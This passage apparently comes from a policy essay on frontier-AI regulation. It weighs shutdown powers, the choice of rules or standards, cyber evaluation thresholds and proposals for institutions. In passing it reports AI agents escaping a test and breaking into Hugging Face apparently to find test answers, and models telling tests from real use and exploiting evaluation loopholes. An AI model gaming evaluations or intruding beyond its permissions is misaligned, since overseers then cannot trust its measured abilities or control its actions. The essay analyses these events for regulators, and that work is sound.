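Governments want discretion because they expect to face dangers that nobody listed. A rule that names only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escapes would not cover a different kind of catastrophe. An official may also have to act on intelligence too sensitive to show a company. Newsom's office, in a statement reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), argues that without authority to act, AI development could lead to more dangerous incidents and even a loss of human control. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his September order as reviving that bill's shutdown requirement. The new proposal goes further, since the state could order a shutdown itself.

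Some in government also want fixed conditions. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. An official with an express power does not have to stretch an export law, and a company is less likely to win in court by arguing that the power does not exist. Members of Congress have a further reason to want conditions, which let them check whether the executive is using the power against a company that has displeased it. Anthropic had a public quarrel with the Trump administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February.

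Developers mostly ask for conditions on the power to stop a model. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Dario Amodei said after the June order that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology, but he called the concern in this case vague and blamed a misunderstanding. Customers have similar worries. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said the order was the first time a government had blocked an AI model already in use, and expected it to happen again. A bank that has built its fraud checks on one model can plan for a shutdown much better if it knows what would cause one.

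Still, a developer usually gains when someone uses judgement to decide how much of a model to stop. A rule that required a complete shutdown whenever a model crossed a set line would cut off legitimate users such as hospitals as well as hackers. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for only some users or purposes, or only until a missing safeguard is in place. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider whether its shutdown rules could disrupt critical infrastructure.

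Anthropic's draft combines high figures, an imminence test and a judge, each of which lowers the risk of a mistaken suspension but raises the risk of missing a danger. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so that balance deserves close scrutiny. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft may cover more models, because its compute threshold of 10^25 would include efficient models that the FRONTIER Act misses, but a government would find it harder to stop any one of them.

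Fixed conditions can also help a shutdown power survive a constitutional challenge. Wiblin expects companies to argue that a California shutdown order denies them due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power, which let federal inspectors immediately close a coal mine that endangered the public. It did so partly because the statute defined the danger fairly specifically and the mine's owner could get an answer to a request for relief within five days. A California law that used SB 53's figures, specified how soon the harm had to be likely, and guaranteed a hearing within days would be easier to defend than one that let an official act whenever there was "an emergency".

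## When to replace a standard with a rule

Frontier AI laws use open wording for their hardest questions, such as which risks are material and which safeguards are adequate. A legislature can leave a question open while nobody knows the answer and write the answer into a rule once somebody does, but it is hard to tell when the answer is known.

### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for starting with standards and moving towards rules. It places requirements on a spectrum from open-ended principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as an order to test a model by following a particular protocol. It recommends that policymakers choose a point on the spectrum separately for each requirement. For example, a law could specify exactly what goes into an incident report but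 include little detail about how to train a model.

The detail can also go in statutes, in regulations that agencies write under them, or in voluntary standards published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each layer is more specific than the one above it, so the wording of a statute does not show how specific the whole regime will be. "Appropriate safeguards" in a statute might lead to fifty pages of regulations or to none.

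Schuett and colleagues judge how specific a requirement can usefully be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They decide who should write the detail by asking which body has the expertise, how often the text will need changing, whether that body's interests match the law's purpose, and whether a higher authority can overrule it.

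They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper of 2023. Six of their answers show the range.

| Practice | How specific the requirement can be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the government information about models | Quite specific | Officials know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to hold back |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Established programmes offer a model to copy |
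| Securing model weights | In between | Security agencies understand attackers, but attacks specific to AI are new |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Methods change fast, and a developer knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities |
| Setting capability thresholds and matching safeguards | Abstract | Experts disagree about both |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |

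Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles, but only under close supervision. Before deploying a system, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and the law would become more rule-based as best practices emerged.

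Regulation does not always move from standards to rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. These did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many considered them overly burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators started out knowing less.

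### What has changed since 2024

Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions, and accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them failed.

| Assumption in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly still true. The July attack showed how agents can escape a test, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe |
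| Many safety practices are new | Less true of incident reports and published frameworks, still true of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Developers are best placed to invent safeguards | Still true. Outside testers depend on them for access |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, with more evidence |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still true in the US states, less so in Brussels, where the Commission can now demand documents and test models |
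| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than write detailed rules | Untested in public |
| Developers can cope with uncertain requirements | True of the largest |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This new evidence on incentives is a reason to put some commitments into law, even if the wording is vague.

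Regulators' expertise has grown more slowly than the plan required. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That amount is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Congress has not enacted the draft.

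Schuett and colleagues set three conditions for a rule-based approach: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can put them into words, people outside the companies can develop safety measures about as well as people inside, and legal certainty is a key aim. By late 2026 the first condition held for reporting, record-keeping and giving outside testers access, but not for deciding how much dangerous help from a model is too much. Outsiders still could not match the companies at developing safety measures. Legal certainty had become more important, since the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed customers how an unpredictable decision could harm them.

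Schuett and colleagues recommended principles only in combination with close supervision, but the American states adopted the principles without the supervision. California, for example, has no official who can reject a weak framework. If SB 53 fails to prevent a disaster, that will therefore be poor evidence against starting with principles.

### One requirement at four levels

Testing for dangerous cyber capability shows what changes as a requirement becomes more specific. These four texts are invented.

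| Requirement | What a regulator must know to apply it |
|---|---|
| "Frontier models should be safe." | Which dangers count, how likely they are, and how much risk is too much |
| "A developer must not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of a serious cyberattack." | How much the model adds to what attackers can already do, and how much its safeguards take away |
| "Before release, an independent team must test whether the model, with its safeguards off, can break into a realistic company network without human help, and must report the result to the regulator." | What a realistic network looks like, who is competent to run the test, and whether they brought out the model's full ability |
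| "A developer must not give the public unrestricted access to a model that completes more than 8 of the 40 tasks in Network Test 2." | Only the score. But whoever wrote the rule had to know that the score predicts real attacks and that 8 is the right number |

Replacing a standard with a more specific rule still requires the knowledge to judge the danger, but drafters need it when they write the rule, rather than officials when they apply the standard. Current tests are a poor source of that knowledge.

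Cyber tests quickly become too easy for new models. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated its existing cyber evaluations. It solved nearly every task in Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, when given 30 attempts at each. Once every leading model does that, neither the test nor a pass mark set a year earlier can distinguish the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones.

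The number of attempts matters as much as the pass mark. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.9^10) and a 96% chance in 30. A single-attempt test therefore understates the danger when an attacker can keep trying without consequence, but it may be more accurate when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

Luck can also decide the result of a short test. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks. It solves 10 on average, which exceeds the limit of 8, but it has a 30% chance of solving 8 or fewer. If the developer can run the test three times and report the lowest score, the chance of staying within the limit rises to 66%. A workable rule would have to specify which run counts and who conducts it.

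A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Schuett and colleagues explain that tools, better prompts and further training can significantly raise a model's measured ability, and that the best way to do this varies by model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments by scientists from many countries, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have been looking for the answers to a cyber test. If they had found and used them, their scores would have been meaningless, although the break-in itself was strong evidence that they could hack.

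These faults make a pass mark more useful for imposing restrictions than for lifting them. If a developer must restrict a model after a high score, a wrongly high score denies some customers access until someone examines the model more closely. If a low score entitles the developer to release the model, one badly run test can lead to the release of a dangerous model. A drafter could therefore require restrictions above the limit of 8 and keep the general duty about unreasonable risk for every model below it.

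The federal government already uses a specific but secret test to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". President Trump's Executive Order 14409 defines them using a classified benchmark of cyber capability, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training on it, but it also removes the main advantage of a rule, because developers cannot work out in advance whether their models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists, which advises on science policy, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

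A test also needs a consequence for failing it. When the Commerce Department announced tests of new models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, the government did not disclose what it would do about a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

### Car brakes

Dean Ball argued in early 2024 that nobody knew enough to write technical standards for AI. In *Science, Standards, Laws*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he quoted the federal standard for car brakes. A car must stop five times from 60 miles per hour, slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second, and then stop five more times as hard as it can within set limits. A second test requires ten initial stops instead of five.

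Ball argued that a court can sensibly hold a carmaker responsible for failed brakes because rules define what counts as a working brake. He feared that without equivalent rules for AI, courts might treat every misuse of a model as its developer's fault. He wanted research to come first, then technical standards, then laws that require companies to meet them.

The history of car law is the best reply to him, because there the open-textured standard came decades before the rules. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, upheld a verdict against Buick for a driver thrown from his car when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Courts held carmakers to reasonable care for half a century before the first federal car safety standards took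 effect in 1968.

Ball could answer that cars crashed often enough for courts and engineers to learn from the crashes, whereas nobody wants to learn about AI from repeated catastrophes. That is a good argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but it also weakens his case for delay, because a legislature that waits for mature science may have nothing in force when the first catastrophe happens.

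Ball no longer proposes simply to wait. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. Ball argued that the government should stay out of the detailed work because agencies adopt new technology slowly, Congress often underfunds them, and companies may not trust them with commercial secrets.

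According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball complained in June 2026 that Trump's supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory approval system in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. He wanted government-certified auditors to check each company against its own safety framework. Ball also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, with Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the case for starting with principles. Their disagreement has therefore narrowed to who should supervise and whether supervision should be compulsory.

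### Who should have written the criteria

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, formerly its head of mission alignment, blamed safety advocates for not producing usable criteria for releasing models. The complaint has some merit. "Do not release a dangerous model" gives an engineer nothing to measure, and the cyber example shows that even a prescribed method can still be far from providing a defensible pass mark.

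The advocates' best answer is that they did write criteria, and the companies weakened them. Schuett and colleagues credit METR with first developing safety policies in which a company names dangerous capabilities, commits to testing for them, specifies the safeguards each would require, and promises to pause if it cannot provide them. Several leading companies adopted such policies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were describing what later happened to the promises to pause. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that the companies both write the standards and check their own compliance.

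The companies also hold most of the information needed to write a good criterion, including unreleased test results and records of attempted misuse. An outsider who proposes a limit of 8 tasks out of 40 cannot check it against that evidence. OpenAI and its rivals are therefore at least partly to blame for the missing criteria.

Much of the dispute is about what should happen while no criterion exists. If a company may release its model by default, it loses nothing while the criterion is missing. If it must first persuade a regulator with a safety case, the missing criterion delays the release, which gives the company a strong reason to help develop one. But a cautious regulator could then hold back a useful model for months without being able to say what evidence would be enough.

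Ball now also works for OpenAI, as head of strategic futures, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote his essay on brakes before taking that job, but OpenAI would gain from a longer wait for binding standards.

### Building the institutions first

Gillian Hadfield thinks that if nobody can write the rules yet, the legislature should start by creating institutions that will learn how to, not by arguing over criteria. She identifies two deficits in current AI governance: private companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, with little public input, and there is no established science for measuring or reducing that risk.

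Her simplest proposal is a register of frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data it used, which tests it ran, and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work, so suspending a registration could take a dangerous model off the market quickly. The register would depend on a bright-line rule, an initial size threshold just above the largest model of 2023, meant to help gather the knowledge needed for later rules.

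Such a register would give California's Department of Technology the information it lacks when it recommends a new compute threshold, provided the register's own threshold was low enough to include efficient models.

For the safety requirements themselves, Hadfield wants the government to state outcomes and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. One outcome might be that a model makes it no easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each regulator would turn that into tests and procedures, and every developer would have to sign up with one of the regulators. The government would judge them by their results and could withdraw their licences.

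However, the government still needs to measure the outcome. It can do this for self-driving cars, one of Hadfield's examples, because crashes are frequent enough to compare with those of human drivers. Measurement works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a private regulator with a clean record may only have been lucky. Hadfield concedes that the scheme depends entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the regulators.

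Officials could judge some parts of the regulators' work without waiting for a disaster by planting a known weakness in a test model and seeing which regulators found it. This would measure their skill at finding problems, but not whether they had chosen the right level of risk. Hadfield also expects competition to fund new testing methods, which a committee drafting a standard does not fund.

She argues that private regulators are probably no easier for industry to capture than public ones, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers. That threat is credible only if the government can move those customers to another regulator. If two firms regulate every frontier developer, officials may hesitate to revoke either one's licence.

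In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, a standards body that would develop benchmarks of AI risk and apply them to new models before general release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would volunteer their models and the leading laboratories would fund the body. Tech Policy Press criticises this arrangement for placing the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Hadfield points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's rules. Hassabis's body would be much more credible with a similar public check.

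### Waiting too long

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company, a Tennessee drug maker, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, and American law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

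The Food and Drug Administration could seize the remaining bottles only because of their label. Massengill had called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal ground to act. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933 but did not pass one until June 1938.

In California's case against OpenAI, general laws gave Bonta more to work with than the 1906 food and drug law gave the FDA, but his easiest claim also concerns what a company told the public.

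Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the government, before selling a new drug, that they had tested its safety by all methods "reasonably applicable". It did not list forbidden solvents. Because the wording was open, officials could demand better tests as the science improved. The case shows the danger of having no requirement, and gives some support to combining a standard with government review.

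### Fixing too early

American headlamp rules show the opposite error. The federal standard that took effect in 1968 allowed a headlamp to produce either a high beam or a low beam. This was sensible when drivers could only switch between the two, and it protected oncoming drivers from glare. Engineers later built lamps that detect other vehicles with a camera and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle them. These lamps served the rule's purpose better, but regulators read the standard as forbidding them.

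In 2013, Toyota asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to change its standard limiting headlamps to two beams. Carmakers were already selling lamps in Europe that the standard barred. The agency changed it in February 2022, after Congress told it to. The two-beam limit had lasted 54 years. Holmes's rule that drivers must get out at railway crossings lasted less than seven years, because another driver's lawsuit brought it back to the Supreme Court.

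A compulsory cyber test could last just as long for the same reason. Companies would have built their procedures around it, auditors would know how to check it, and an agency with other work to do would have to prove that a replacement was better. An old headlamp still lights the road, though not as well as a new one, but a saturated or compromised test may make a dangerous model look safe.

In Kaplow's calculation, whether a rule justifies the cost of writing it depends partly on how long its drafters expect it to remain useful. They could write that estimate into the rule as an expiration date. A regulation might require Network Test 2 for 18 months, after which the requirement would lapse unless the agency renewed or replaced it. The general duty not to create an unreasonable risk would stay in force throughout. An agency that missed the date would lose the convenience of the test but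 could still enforce the general duty, so it would not have to rely on a labeling error, as the FDA did in 1937.
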